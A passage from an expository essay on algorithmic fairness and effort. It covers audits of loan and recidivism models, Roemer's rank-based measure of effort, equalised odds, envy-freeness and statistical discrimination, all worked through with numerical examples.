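| Race parity, all households | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Individual fairness with effort | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Within bands of effort, the random forest still did best on race and age. It was weak on sex in the two highest bands with enough people to compare, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, and XGBoost did best in the higher of the two. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a lender who cares about sex parity might choose XGBoost, and that this would encourage people to make more effort. The second conclusion depends on how people would respond to the scores.

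The finding is narrower than it seems, even as a description of the two models. No White or Asian household can reach a score of 0.4, so the comparison of men and women in those bands excludes both groups. The Black households in the top band are those whose incomes stayed level or rose by up to $8,000, which hardly suggests exceptional effort. XGBoost also got the lowest score on the individual version, so a lender who relied on that version would pick the random forest instead. The most accurate model was logistic regression.

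The audit's outcome is also broader than a missed payment. Nguyen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the survey asked how often people had carried an unpaid credit card balance in the past year, and that they counted anyone who had done so even once as having missed a payment. Someone who carries a balance but pays the required minimum on time every month therefore counts as a bad risk, although most lenders would want them as customers.

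A second audit used Maryland court records to predict whether defendants would be arrested for a violent offence within a year. The effort-related feature was the number of past arrests, and since fewer is better, the formula becomes inertia × [1 − σ(average acceleration)]. Zubin Jelveh, one of the researchers, explained the idea to Robinson by comparing two people with the same total of ten arrests, one arrested increasingly often and the other less and less.

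The formula picks up that difference, but it can also score a person with recent arrests above a person with none. A Black defendant whose arrests fell from three in year two to one in year four scores 0.73, while a Black defendant with no arrests in any of the four years scores 0.5, because their record hasn't changed. And since arrests depend on the police as well as on the person, someone's score can rise because officers have started to patrol a different street.

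In this audit, a decision tree had the best sex parity over all defendants (0.92), followed by LightGBM, a relative of XGBoost, at 0.91. LightGBM did better than the decision tree in most of the bands from 0.3 to 0.9, and Nguyen and colleagues again suggested that it might suit a court that wants to encourage both sexes to make more effort. White defendants are missing from nearly all of those bands, for the same reason as before.

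### No direction, and room to cheat

One limitation Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge is that they ask for similar outcomes where effort is similar but do not require that more effort lead to a better outcome. They left this open because philosophers disagree about whether rewards should depend on effort or talent.

Neither the individual version nor parity within bands tests whether a rule rewards effort, so that has to be checked separately. Suppose a White and a Black household have the same four incomes, rising from $40,000 in year two to $60,000 in year four. Their totals are identical, but their effort scores are 0.24 and 0.73. With equal weight on effort and total, the distance between them is √(½ × 0.49²), or about 0.346. A model can therefore give them risk scores 34 percentage points apart without penalty, whichever household it rates as riskier. It could rate the Black household,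 which has about three times the effort score, as 34 points more likely to miss a payment. Similarly, a model that gave everyone in the low bands a risk of 20% and everyone in the high bands a risk of 60% would satisfy parity within bands.

The other limitation is fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair by measuring it in a convenient way. An auditor who wanted a model to pass could pick the years or the stand-in for inertia that produced the best result. Because the formula uses only two of the four years, shifting the four-year window can change the score a lot. A household that earns $60,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $45,000 over five years scores 0.73 on the first four years and 0.44 on the last four, before accounting for inertia.

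### Rank within a group

Economists had worked on this problem much earlier, in the theory of equal opportunity. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, divides a population into types of people who share the circumstances for which society does not hold them responsible, such as their parents' income. If children from poor families leave school earlier on average, Roemer treats that pattern as a circumstance too, since no individual child is responsible for it. He concludes that we should measure how hard someone has tried by their rank within their own type.

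In Roemer's example, effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. Someone at 1.25 exerts more effort than everyone else in the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the people in the advantaged one. The median person puts in 1.5 in the advantaged type and 0.75 in the disadvantaged type, and Roemer counts these two people as having tried equally hard. *Equality of opportunity*, a survey of the field by Roemer and Trannoy (2013), calls the raw amount the level of effort and the rank within a type the degree of effort.

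Roemer's measure does not require observing effort if three assumptions hold. Rank within a type must be the right measure of how hard a person tried. Effort must account for all differences in outcome between people of the same type under the same policy. More effort must also lead to a better outcome. The person at the 60th percentile of income in a type is then also at the 60th percentile of effort, so income data are enough to measure effort.

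In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer compares Jack, a White man from an advantaged background, with Jill, a Black woman from a disadvantaged one. Both are at the 60th percentile of income for their type, so Roemer counts their effort as equal, even if Jack studied for many more hours. He adds that this is reasonable only if we have a causal explanation of why Jill's circumstances made studying harder.

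Rank has an advantage over the force-based measure because nobody has to decide in advance how much harder life is for one group. Households are ranked by their results within their own group, so White and Black households both span the full range of ranks. Sex can be included as easily as race, by putting men and women into different types.

The same feature means rank can't show whether a group has begun to invest more, because the average rank in every group is always 50%. If every woman in a country doubled her training hours, no woman's rank would change. A rule could also widen the gap in hours between two groups without changing anyone's rank. Ranks can help us judge whether a lender treats people who tried equally hard alike, but we need the raw level of effort to see whether effort rises or the gap closes.

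The results also depend heavily on how finely one divides the population. Roemer describes a division by sex, race, town or country, four levels of family income and four of IQ, which makes 128 types. A population of a million would have about 8,000 people in each type, enough to rank them reliably, but the 704 households in the survey would have only five or six. With few types, however, unmeasured circumstances count as effort. If the types reflect only parents' income, a talented person seems to have tried harder than an untalented one. Roemer calls using few types a politically conservative choice, since it attributes much to effort and little to circumstance. He also concedes that the method does not separate effort from luck. His later remedy is to measure more circumstances. Sweden can do this because its population register allows over a thousand types, but hardly any other country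 has the data.

### The case against ranks

Roemer and the economist Julian Betts used these ranks to work out how American schools should divide their budget so that young men's later wages depended as little as possible on how educated their parents were. Jenkins reports in *Effort as Responsibility* that their answer was to spend $5,360 on a pupil whose parents had less than eight years of schooling and $1,110 on one with a parent who had been to college.

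Jenkins admires the ambition but thinks that ranks fail to isolate what people are responsible for. He compares two students at the same low percentile of their types, one at a school in a poor area with few jobs or other openings and the other at a top private school. By rank, they have made equally little effort. Jenkins argues that trying or failing to try is quite a different thing for people with such different possibilities, and that living with injustice changes what a person believes is possible. In terms of the payoff formula, the student in the poor area may have judged correctly that more study would bring almost nothing, while the private-school student passed up a large reward.

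One could reply that such experiences are circumstances and should be part of how types are defined. Jenkins accepts that this would answer the practical part of his objection, but he asks whether the way a person copes with injustice is part of their background or part of who they are. He finds a similar problem within types, because chance plays a large part in everyone's life. One poor student may work harder than another because a teacher happened to take an interest, and in the ranks this would count as the student's own doing.

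Roemer replies to such critics that policymakers deal in statistics and need to be only approximately right. That is a fair reply for dividing a school budget, since errors about individuals tend to average out over thousands of pupils, but it is less convincing when a lender uses a person's effort score to decide on their loan.

Roemer holds that children are not responsible for their actions until some age in adolescence. If that age is 16, he argues, everything a person did before then should count as circumstance rather than effort. A university would then have to treat an applicant's school marks from before 16 as part of their background, and could count only the last two years or so before admission as effort.

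Both measures estimate effort from results, so they also share some limitations. Neither separates improvement from gaming, so a student who cheats his way up the ranking of his type counts as having tried harder than those he passes. Neither registers effort that achieves nothing. Roemer explicitly leaves out useless effort, such as that of people with mistaken ideas about what leads to success. But people who misjudge how much each feature counts in a lender's score make this kind of effort, and they work as hard as they would have if it had succeeded. If one group has poorer information about the rule, its members will seem to have made less effort than they did.

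The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Norman Daniels have objected that collecting facts about people's circumstances invades their privacy. Roemer replies that a small random sample is enough. In his example, a health ministry studies the lives of a few patients, works out how much to spend on each disease, and then gives everyone with the same disease the same treatment without asking how they live. An auditor could similarly check a lender's model by questioning a sample of borrowers who agreed to answer questions about their childhood and working hours. But a lender that wanted to reward each applicant for effort would have to question every applicant.

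## Equal decisions for equal effort: what this does to incentives

Suppose a lender could see exactly how much effort each applicant had made and applied parity given effort directly. Everyone who made effort e would then have the same chance of acceptance, p(e), regardless of sex or race.

If everyone faces the same curve, a person who raises their effort from 0.4 to 0.5 increases their chance of a good decision by p(0.5) − p(0.4) in either group. As long as a good decision is worth the same to everyone, the marginal reward is equal at each level of effort. How much effort people choose also depends on how burdensome it is for them, which parity given effort doesn't change.

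### One curve, two levels of effort

Let the chance of acceptance be 0.2 + 0.6e for everyone, and let a good decision be worth 1. Effort e costs ce²/2, where c is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. Each person then chooses e to maximise

payoff = 0.2 + 0.6e − ce²/2

Each extra unit of effort brings a benefit of 0.6 at a marginal cost of ce, so people increase their effort until ce = 0.6. This gives an effort of 0.6 in A and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 in B. Although the rule ignores group membership and treats equal effort equally, people in B make a third less effort, and the lender accepts 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 44% of them, compared with 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 56% of people in A.

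The lender can change the slope without breaking parity. Here are four straight-line rules, each of which accepts half of the people whose effort is 0.5:

| Chance of acceptance | Effort in A | Effort in B | Gap in effort | Accepted in A | Accepted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.35 + 0.3e | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 44% | 41% |
| 0.2 + 0.6e | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 56% | 44% |
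| 0.05 + 0.9e | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 86% | 59% |

A steeper rule makes both groups put in more effort and widens the gap between them. B always puts in two thirds as much effort as A, because effort is proportional to 1/c when costs take this form. The flat rule in the top row is a lottery, which satisfies parity given effort and closes the gap but gives nobody a reason to try.

Other acceptance curves give different results. Suppose the lender accepts 80% of people whose effort reaches a bar and 20% of everyone else, so that reaching the bar is worth 0.6. With the bar at 0.8, reaching it costs 0.32 in A and 0.48 in B, so everyone reaches it and the two groups make equal effort. With the bar at 1, reaching it costs 0.5 in A and 0.75 in B, so everyone in A makes the full effort and everyone in B makes none. Both rules satisfy parity given effort. Equal effort at 0.8 also depends on everyone in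 a group having the same cost. If costs vary within groups, some people in each will fall short of any bar, and B will usually have more of them.

### What an auditor can and cannot infer

Parity given effort describes decisions a lender has already made, and these may not reflect the incentives people face. One reason is that approval may rise with effort even when effort doesn't cause approval. Suppose a lender approves people whose parents own a house, and in both groups the children of homeowners happen to take more evening classes. People who take more classes then get more loans, equally so in both groups, even though taking a class doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting a loan.

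The other is that an auditor can compare groups only at levels of effort where both are present. In the worked example, everyone in A is at 0.6 and everyone in B is at 0.4, so the auditor has nothing to compare. The lender could stop rewarding B for effort beyond 0.4, and people in B would behave exactly as before. The records would show no unequal treatment, because no one in B would have gone above 0.4.

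Both problems affect Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that a lender could encourage effort by choosing XGBoost, the model that was most even between the sexes in the highest band. A model that gave every household the same risk score would be the lottery from the table above, yet it would get a perfect 1 in every band on their measure.

Three invented models show how the measure relates to incentives. The figures are average predicted risks, in percentage points, for people in a lower and a higher effort band.

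| | Men, lower to higher band | Women, lower to higher band | Parity in lower band | Parity in higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 to 40 | 40 to 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 40 to 30 | 44 to 33 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Model 3 | 40 to 30 | 40 to 36 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

An auditor who looks for parity in the higher band would choose Model 1, even though it gives nobody a reason to move up. Model 2 does worse on that test, but under it, moving up lowers a man's risk score by 10 points and a woman's by 11.

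Model 3 partly supports the worry about a model that becomes less even as effort rises. Men and women start level, but women gain 4 points from moving up and men gain 10, so women have less reason to try. A drop in parity from one band to the next can therefore be a useful sign that the sexes face different rewards, but it can't show whether either reward is large or which sex has the smaller one.

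An auditor who wants to know about incentives could instead raise the income in a household's record and run the model again. Repeating this for many men and women would show how much each gains from the same change. The auditor would also need the lender's cut-off, since a lower risk score doesn't help someone who would have got the loan anyway or who would still be refused.

### Effort as a yes-or-no choice

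Much of the theory simplifies effort to a single choice, such as whether to take a course or obey a regulation. If the decision-maker is trying to detect that very choice, what counts is again the gap between the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* gives the condition for making the effort, which the paper calls complying:

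cost of effort ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

With only two levels of effort, parity given effort requires every group to have the same acceptance rate among people who complied, and the same among people who did not. This condition is equalised odds, so it gives every group the same incentive to comply.

A rule can give two groups the same incentive to comply without satisfying equalised odds. Suppose a loan is worth $2,000 to a borrower, and the lender approves 80% of those who comply and 30% of those who don't in group A, but 60% and 10% in group B. Both approval rates differ between the groups, so the rule violates equalised odds. But complying raises the chance of approval by 50 percentage points in each group, so it is worth $1,000 in both. Someone who would have to spend $300 to comply does so in either group, and someone who would have to spend $1,500 does not. Equal opportunity requires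 only equal true positive rates, so it can leave incentives unequal. If the lender approved 80% of compliers in both groups but 30% of non-compliers in A and 10% in B, complying would be worth $1,000 in A and $1,400 in B.

Equal incentives still leave unequal effort when costs differ. In one of the paper's examples, costs follow a bell curve centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Some people have negative costs, which means that they would comply without any reward, as some people take a course because they enjoy it. If one unit is $1,000 and TPR − FPR is 0.5 in both groups, the shares who comply are:

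| Value of the loan | What effort brings | Comply in A | Comply in B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 50% | 16% | 34 |
| $1,000 | $500 | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 84% | 50% | 34 |
| $4,000 | $2,000 | 98% | 84% | 14 |

As in the straight-line example, a stronger incentive raises effort in both groups. Here, the gap widens at first and then narrows because group A runs out of people to persuade. So whether a stronger incentive helps the disadvantaged group catch up depends on how many people in each group are close to changing their minds, and a lender can't learn that from its error rates.

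Equalised odds no longer ensures equal incentives if effort improves a person's chance of becoming qualified but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that 70% of people in group A who take a course become qualified, but only 50% in group B, where the teaching is worse. Without a course, 20% of either group become qualified. The lender approves 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people, whatever their group, so it meets equalised odds.

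| | Approved after the course | Approved without it | Gain from the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 59% | 24% | 35 points |
| Group B | 45% | 24% | 21 points |

People in B gain much less from the same effort, and parity given effort fails. The lender's rule treats equally qualified people equally, so it is not at fault in the usual sense. But an equalised-odds audit would not show why people in B stay away from the course.

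### A decision-maker who wants only compliance

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which a decision-maker with no interest in fairness would still choose equalised odds, which are usually treated as a constraint that society imposes. Its example is a court that wants as little crime as possible.

In their model, each person compares what crime would bring with what they could get legally. Suppose crime would bring someone $5,000, legal work would bring $2,000, and a conviction would be as bad as losing $10,000. Crime brings $3,000 more than legal work, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of conviction by less than 3,000/10,000, or 30 percentage points. For someone who has no legal work and would make $8,000 from crime, the limit is 80 points. The groups may differ in how many people are in each situation, for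 instance because one group has fewer legal jobs open to it.

The court sees noisy evidence about each person and must commit to a rule in advance. To deter as many people as possible, it should maximize the gap between a guilty person's and an innocent person's chance of conviction. It does this by convicting whenever a guilty person would be more likely than an innocent one to produce the evidence. This rule doesn't depend on how many people in a group are tempted. If evidence relates to guilt in the same way in both groups, the court uses the same cut-off for both, so their error rates are equal.

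A numerical example shows how this rule differs from one based on the predicted probability of guilt. Suppose evidence is a score that averages 0 for innocent people and 2 for guilty ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The best cut-off is 1, which convicts 84% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent, a difference of 68 points. Suppose also that crime rates are fixed at 10% in group A and 30% in group B. Guilty and innocent people are equally likely to score exactly 1, so that score leaves the probability of guilt at the group's crime rate. The court therefore convicts borderline people in A who are 10% likely to be guilty, and borderline people in B who are 30% likely.

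A court that convicted anyone more than 50% likely to be guilty would seem more even-handed. It would have to use different cut-offs, because it would count a person's group as evidence:

| | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Extra chance of conviction from offending, A | Same, B | Innocent people convicted, A | Same, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off on the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68 points | 68 points | 16% | 16% |
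| Same probability of guilt | 2.10 | 1.42 | 44 points | 64 points | 2% | 8% |

The probability rule deters less in both groups, and least in the group that offends less. Jung and colleagues explain that people can't change their group, so using it as evidence only distorts the reward for behaving well. Their advice to ignore group depends on people responding to incentives. If the rule could not affect crime rates, a single threshold on the probability of guilt would be more accurate.

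The table also shows that minimising crime ignores the harm of convicting innocent people. The court in the top row convicts one in six innocent people, and with these crime rates 63% of the people it convicts in A are innocent, against 31% in B. Few people would accept that in a real court. Jung and colleagues have shown that equalised odds are compatible with the natural aim of minimising crime, but most decision-makers also care about their mistakes. A lender, for example, loses money on each borrower who defaults.

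Their result also applies only to people whose evidence reaches the court. In an extension where police choose whom to search, the court's best rule still equalises error rates among those searched, but the incentive to obey the law becomes the chance of being searched multiplied by the difference in conviction rates. If police search 20% of A and 40% of B, offending raises the chance of conviction by about 14 points in A and 27 in B. Jung and colleagues point out that records usually contain only the people who were searched, so researchers who find equal error rates in them can't conclude that the groups face equal incentives.

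### Why equal incentives may still be unfair

In the loan example, the lender approves 80% of people who comply and 30% of those who don't in A, and 60% and 10% in B. People in both groups have the same reason to make an effort, but those in A are better off. A person who spends $300 to comply expects 0.8 × 2,000 − 300 = $1,300 in A and $900 in B. A person who does nothing expects $600 in A and $200 in B. Everyone in B would expect $400 more if the lender treated them as members of A.

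Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, call a rule envy-free if nobody, knowing their own circumstances and choosing their best response, would prefer to be in the other group. They prove that, for binary decisions, envy-freeness is equivalent to equalised odds, provided that group membership itself does not affect preferences. People who find effort easy will comply whichever group they are in, so those in one group will envy the other unless the true positive rates are equal. People who find effort very hard will not comply in either group, so those in one group will envy the other unless the false positive rates are equal. Each group contains both kinds of people, so both rates must match.

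Incentives depend only on the difference between the rates at which compliers and non-compliers get the favourable decision, but people also care about how high those rates are. Equalised odds add to equal incentives by making the rates themselves equal across groups. When there are only two possible decisions, equalised odds are equivalent to equal incentives with no envy between groups, but this no longer holds when there are more. Suppose a lender gives half of the compliers in group A a full loan and the others nothing, and gives every complier in group B a half-size loan worth exactly half as much. Non-compliers in both groups get nothing. Neither group envies the other, and both have equal reason to comply, but compliers in the two groups get each decision at different rates.

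Envy-freeness does little to address disadvantage, because people keep their own costs when they imagine changing groups. A woman who must pay for childcare to work extra shifts compares herself with a man who must pay for it too. If approval rates are 80% and 30% for everyone, she has nothing to envy. Patty and Penn also define a stricter version, in which people choose a group before knowing their own circumstances, and compare it with the philosopher John Rawls's "original position". With the bell curves of costs above and a loan worth $2,000, someone in that position would expect about $1,680 in A and $1,000 in B, so they would prefer A. Patty and Penn note that a rule often can't satisfy this version when the groups' circumstances differ. Parity given effort has the same limit as the weaker version, because it compares people at equal effort and takes what that effort costs them as given.

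### When one group is harder to measure

Everything so far assumes that evidence about effort is equally good for both groups. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys economic models in which an unprejudiced employer treats groups differently because their test scores are not equally reliable. It cites work that traces the unequal evidence to language or communication barriers between employers and minority workers.

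The court example shows the effect on yes-or-no decisions. If the evidence about group B has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, while the averages stay at 0 and 2, the court can convict at best 69% of the guilty and 31% of the innocent in B, a difference of 38 points. In A, it can still reach a difference of 68 points.

| | Incentive in A | Incentive in B |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own best rule | 68 points | 38 points |
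| Same rate of false convictions (31%) | 62 points | 38 points |
| Equalised odds | 38 points | 38 points |

To meet equalised odds, the court has to ignore some of its evidence about A. It could follow the evidence in 56% of A's cases and toss a coin in the rest. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* equalises the error rates with this kind of randomisation. The court can equalise incentives here only by weakening the stronger one, so people in A are deterred much less than before and people in B no more. Jung and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped evidence of this type, equalising only one of the two error rates always leads to less crime than equalising incentives.

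Employers face a similar problem when they set pay. Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, studied workers who decide how much to train before looking for a job. As Fang and Moro present the model, a worker's output is a + bX, where a is ability, X is training and b is how much a unit of training adds. Training costs cX²/2. Employers can't see ability or training, only a test score equal to output plus random noise, and competition makes them pay each worker their best estimate of that worker's output. The estimate is a weighted average:

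pay = w × score + (1 − w) × average output of the worker's group

w = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

If the test is accurate, w is close to 1 and pay follows the score. If the test is noisy, employers rely mostly on the group average. Another unit of training raises the score by b and pay by wb. The worker trains until this gain in pay equals the cost of another unit, cX, which gives X = wb/c. A group with noisier scores has a lower w, so its members train less.

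Suppose that b and c are both 1, and that ability has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The variance of the noise is 0.25 in A and 1 in B, so w is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. People in A then train 0.8 units and earn 0.8 on average, while people in B train 0.5 units and earn 0.5 on average. A person in B of average ability who trained as much as people in A would expect to earn only 0.65. The same effort therefore leads to different expected pay in the two groups, and parity given effort fails, even though employers estimate everyone's output as well as they can.

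Unequal noise makes average pay unequal only through its effect on training. If training were fixed at the same level in both groups, high scorers in B would earn less than people in A with the same score and low scorers would earn more, but the groups' average pay would be equal. Both groups also train less than the efficient amount, which is 1 unit because each unit adds 1 to output. They do so because workers get only part of the return on training that employers can't see.

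Suppose a law now requires employers to use one pay scale for everyone. If the scale is a straight line, each extra point of score adds the same amount to pay in both groups. Noise in the score moves a worker's pay up or down but does not change the expected gain from training, so both groups train the same amount. With groups of equal size, the average variance of the noise is 0.625, so the straight line that best predicts output has a slope of 1/(1 + 0.625) = 0.62.

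| | Training in A | Training in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pay scales | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| One pay scale | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The gap closes, B trains more, and A trains less. Average training falls slightly, as it always does in this model when the groups are equally large and the noise differs between them. The economy can still gain, because a unit of extra training is worth more to a group that trains too little. Output minus the cost of training falls from an average of 0.428 per worker to 0.426. With less noise, 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B, it rises from 0.478 to 0.480. By this formula, the single scale raises the total if the variance of the noise is below half the variance of ability in both groups, and lowers it if the variance of the noise is above half in both.

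Employers would also have a reason to get around such a law. A worker who scores one point above average produces 0.8 more than average if they are in A and 0.5 more if they are in B, but earns 0.62 more in either case. An employer who can still choose whom to hire will prefer high scorers from A and low scorers from B. Enforcing equal pay scales without monitoring hiring could shift the unequal treatment from pay to hiring, and people in B would again have less reason to train.

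The model also depends on employers not being able to see workers' training. If workers can show a diploma, an employer who distrusts a group's test scores may give the diploma more weight, which may give members of that group more reason to get one. They would still have less reason to learn things that no certificate records.

A single pay scale equalises incentives because pay rises in a straight line with the score. Loans, jobs and university places usually depend on a cut-off instead, and a group-blind cut-off doesn't equalise incentives. In the court example, with a cut-off of 1 for both groups, the gap in conviction rates between guilty and innocent people is still 68 points in A and 38 in B, because the evidence about people in B is noisier. A lender that ignores race and sex and approves everyone above the same score can give one group a much weaker reason to become creditworthy,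 just because that group's credit records are a poorer guide to how its members behave.

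## Equal treatment against equal effort: the trade-off

When everyone faces the acceptance curve 0.2 + 0.6e, people in group A make an effort of 0.6 and people in group B make an effort of 0.4, because effort is 1.5 times as burdensome for B. A lender who wants both groups to try equally hard can offer B a steeper curve, such as 0.02 + 0.9e. People in B then increase their effort until 1.5e = 0.9, so they also choose 0.6. The lender accepts 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 56% of them, the same share as in A.

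The two curves cross at an effort of 0.6, and B's is lower below that point. At an effort of 0.3, someone has a 38% chance of acceptance in A but 29% in B. The new curve makes people in B work harder partly by giving them a lower chance of acceptance if they don't. Their average payoff falls from 0.44 − 0.12 = 0.32 to 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29, while A's stays at 0.38. The gap in welfare has therefore grown, even though the gaps in effort and acceptance have closed.

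An auditor who checks parity given effort would miss this, because the lender treats the two groups differently only at effort levels that nobody in either group chooses.

The lender can make up B's loss by raising the whole curve:

| Curve for B | Effort in B | Accepted in B | Average payoff in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.6e | 0.4 | 44% | 0.32 |
| 0.02 + 0.9e | 0.6 | 56% | 0.29 |
| 0.05 + 0.9e | 0.6 | 59% | 0.32 |
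| 0.11 + 0.9e | 0.6 | 65% | 0.38 |

If people in B make an effort of 0.6 and the lender accepts 56% of them, their payoff is 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. To leave B no worse off than before, the lender has to accept 59% of B and 56% of A at the same effort. To give B the same payoff as A, it has to accept 65% of B. No other shape of curve avoids this.

Costs also vary within a group. Switching to 0.02 + 0.9e raises the payoff of a member of B who finds effort as easy as people in A do (c = 1) from 0.38 to about 0.43. It lowers the payoff of a member who finds effort three times as hard (c = 3) from 0.26 to about 0.16. Only members of B with c below 1.25 gain, and they are the ones who find effort easiest.

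### Changing what a decision is worth

The lender can instead leave the curve unchanged and raise the stakes for B. If acceptance is worth 1.5 to people in B instead of 1, the reward for a unit of effort is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and they again choose 0.6. Their chance of acceptance matches A's at every level of effort, and their payoff rises to 1.5 × 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.57. The lender could get the same effort by keeping the value of acceptance at 1 and adding a penalty of 0.5 for rejection, but B's payoff would then be 0.07.

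Penn and Patty work out the general version of this idea in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, where effort is a yes-or-no choice to comply. Their design has two stages, the first of which equalises the error rates. The decision-maker draws a line on the score in each group and approves people above and below it with chosen probabilities. Suppose that scores average 2 for people who comply and 0 for people who don't, with a standard deviation of 1 in A and 2 in B. With the line at 1 in both groups, Penn and Patty's formulas give:

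| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers who score below the line | 16% | 31% |
| Non-compliers who score below the line | 84% | 69% |
| Chance of approval below the line | 44% | 28% |
| Chance of approval above the line | 84% | 100% |
| Compliers approved | 78% | 78% |
| Non-compliers approved | 50% | 50% |

The error rates match, but two people with the same score now have different chances depending on their group. Complying raises anyone's chance by 28 points, compared with 38 points under the earlier version of equalised odds, which used evidence of the same quality. Penn and Patty chose the new version because it simplifies the proof, and they don't recommend it for any particular use.

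In the second stage, the decision-maker adjusts the value of approval in each group until the same share of each group complies. Suppose a lender approves 80% of compliers and 30% of non-compliers in both groups. The cost of complying is spread evenly from $0 to $1,000 in group A and from $0 to $2,000 in group B.

| | A, loan worth $1,000 | B, loan worth $1,000 | B, loan worth $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
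| Gain from complying | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Share who comply | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Approved people who complied | 73% | 47% | 73% |
| Average payoff | $425 | $363 | $850 |

Doubling B's stakes equalises compliance at 50% and achieves predictive parity, meaning that approved borrowers from either group are equally likely to have complied. But people in B now expect to gain twice as much as people in A. If the lender instead kept the loan at $1,000 and fined rejected applicants in B $1,000, just as many would comply, but they would lose $150 on average. In the model, behaviour depends only on the difference in payoff between approval and rejection, so the theory gives the lender no basis for choosing between these policies.

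### Which conditions can hold together

Penn and Patty add two conditions to equalised odds and predictive parity. Equal stakes means that the same decision has the same net consequences in each group. Aligned incentives means that at least as many people in each group comply as would do so if the decision had no consequences for them. Aligned incentives is a weak requirement, because a design can meet it even when one group has no reason to try harder. In their proof, Penn and Patty use such a design, with the advantaged group's stakes set to zero.

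| Conditions | When they can hold together |
|---|---|
| Equalised odds, predictive parity, aligned incentives | Always, if stakes may differ |
| Equalised odds, equal stakes, aligned incentives | Always, if compliance may differ |
| Equalised odds, predictive parity, equal stakes | When some common incentive brings equal shares of both groups to comply |
| All four | When that common incentive is zero or positive |

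Whether a common incentive exists depends on how costs are distributed in the two groups. If at every level of cost fewer people in B than in A find complying worthwhile, B stays behind whatever the common stakes, and only unequal stakes can close the gap. Penn and Patty give three examples with bell-shaped costs. Here they are in dollars, assuming again that complying raises the chance of approval by 50 points:

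| Average cost in A (standard deviation) | Average cost in B (standard deviation) | Comply without any reward, A and B | Stakes that equalise compliance | Both groups then comply at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 ($1,000) | $1,000 ($1,000) | 50% and 16% | $0 for A, $2,000 for B | 50% |
| $0 ($2,000) | $1,000 ($1,000) | 50% and 16% | $4,000 for both | 84% |
| $0 ($2,000) | −$1,000 ($1,000) | 50% and 84% | −$4,000 for both | 16% |

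In the top row, B's costs are A's plus $1,000, so the loan always has to be worth $2,000 more to B than to A. In the middle row, half of A would comply without a reward, but some of its members are very hard to persuade. B's costs cluster around $1,000, so a strong enough reward persuades most of its members to comply, and B catches up with A. In the bottom row, B complies more than A at every positive reward, and the two groups comply equally only if the lender punishes compliance. Equality then comes from lowering compliance in both groups, and aligned incentives fail.

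Small changes in costs only shift the point where the groups meet, so the result in the middle row does not depend on the exact costs chosen. All four conditions are even easier to satisfy when costs are capped. In the example with evenly spread costs, a loan worth $4,000 to everyone makes complying worth $2,000, which covers the highest cost in B, so everybody complies. However, somebody has to pay for such a loan or impose such a penalty.

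The model treats the costs and the noise in the scores as permanent. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows the distribution of costs in each group, which no lender's records contain. It suits choices that people are still making, such as whether to pay tax or follow a regulation, but not a court's judgment of someone's past record, because raising the stakes can't change what that person has already done. Penn and Patty point out that means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision. Those schemes depend on income, though, not sex or race.

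### One rule for everyone, with a limit on the gap

Efthymiou and colleagues use a single set of weights for both groups and look for the best set that limits the difference in effort between them. In a simplified case, schooling is the only feature, and each unit of it raises a person's true quality by 0.6, so the most accurate weight is also 0.6. In their model, effort equals the weight divided by the cost of effort. If that cost is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, effort is 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B. If an outside body allows a gap of only 0.1, the decision-maker has to cut the weight to 0.2. Effort then falls to 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B, so the gap and everyone's effort both shrink by two thirds.

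A decision-maker who uses many features has more options, because effort on one feature can also improve others, as when a course leads to a better job. Effort also depends on what people know, because they infer each feature's weight from decisions about others in their own group. If those decisions are consistent with several values for a weight, people assume the smallest. For example, if nobody in a woman's group has a degree, she can't tell how much a degree would help her and puts no effort into getting one, even though the published rule rewards a degree equally for everyone.

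A measure that treats the groups alike would also penalise a rule that led the disadvantaged group to try harder than the other. An outside body might prefer to forbid only rules that lead the disadvantaged group to try less hard. Efthymiou and colleagues show that this one-sided requirement generally makes the best rule hard to compute. They instead search a smaller set of rules that all satisfy the requirement, and bound how much accuracy this can lose.

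Their other bounds limit the loss from fairness itself. To get the most informative one for accuracy, they take the amount by which the most accurate rule exceeds the permitted gaps, multiply it by a constant that depends on the shape of the set of allowed rules, and square the result. This bound is zero if the most accurate rule doesn't exceed them. Their more general bounds don't depend on the size of the permitted gaps.

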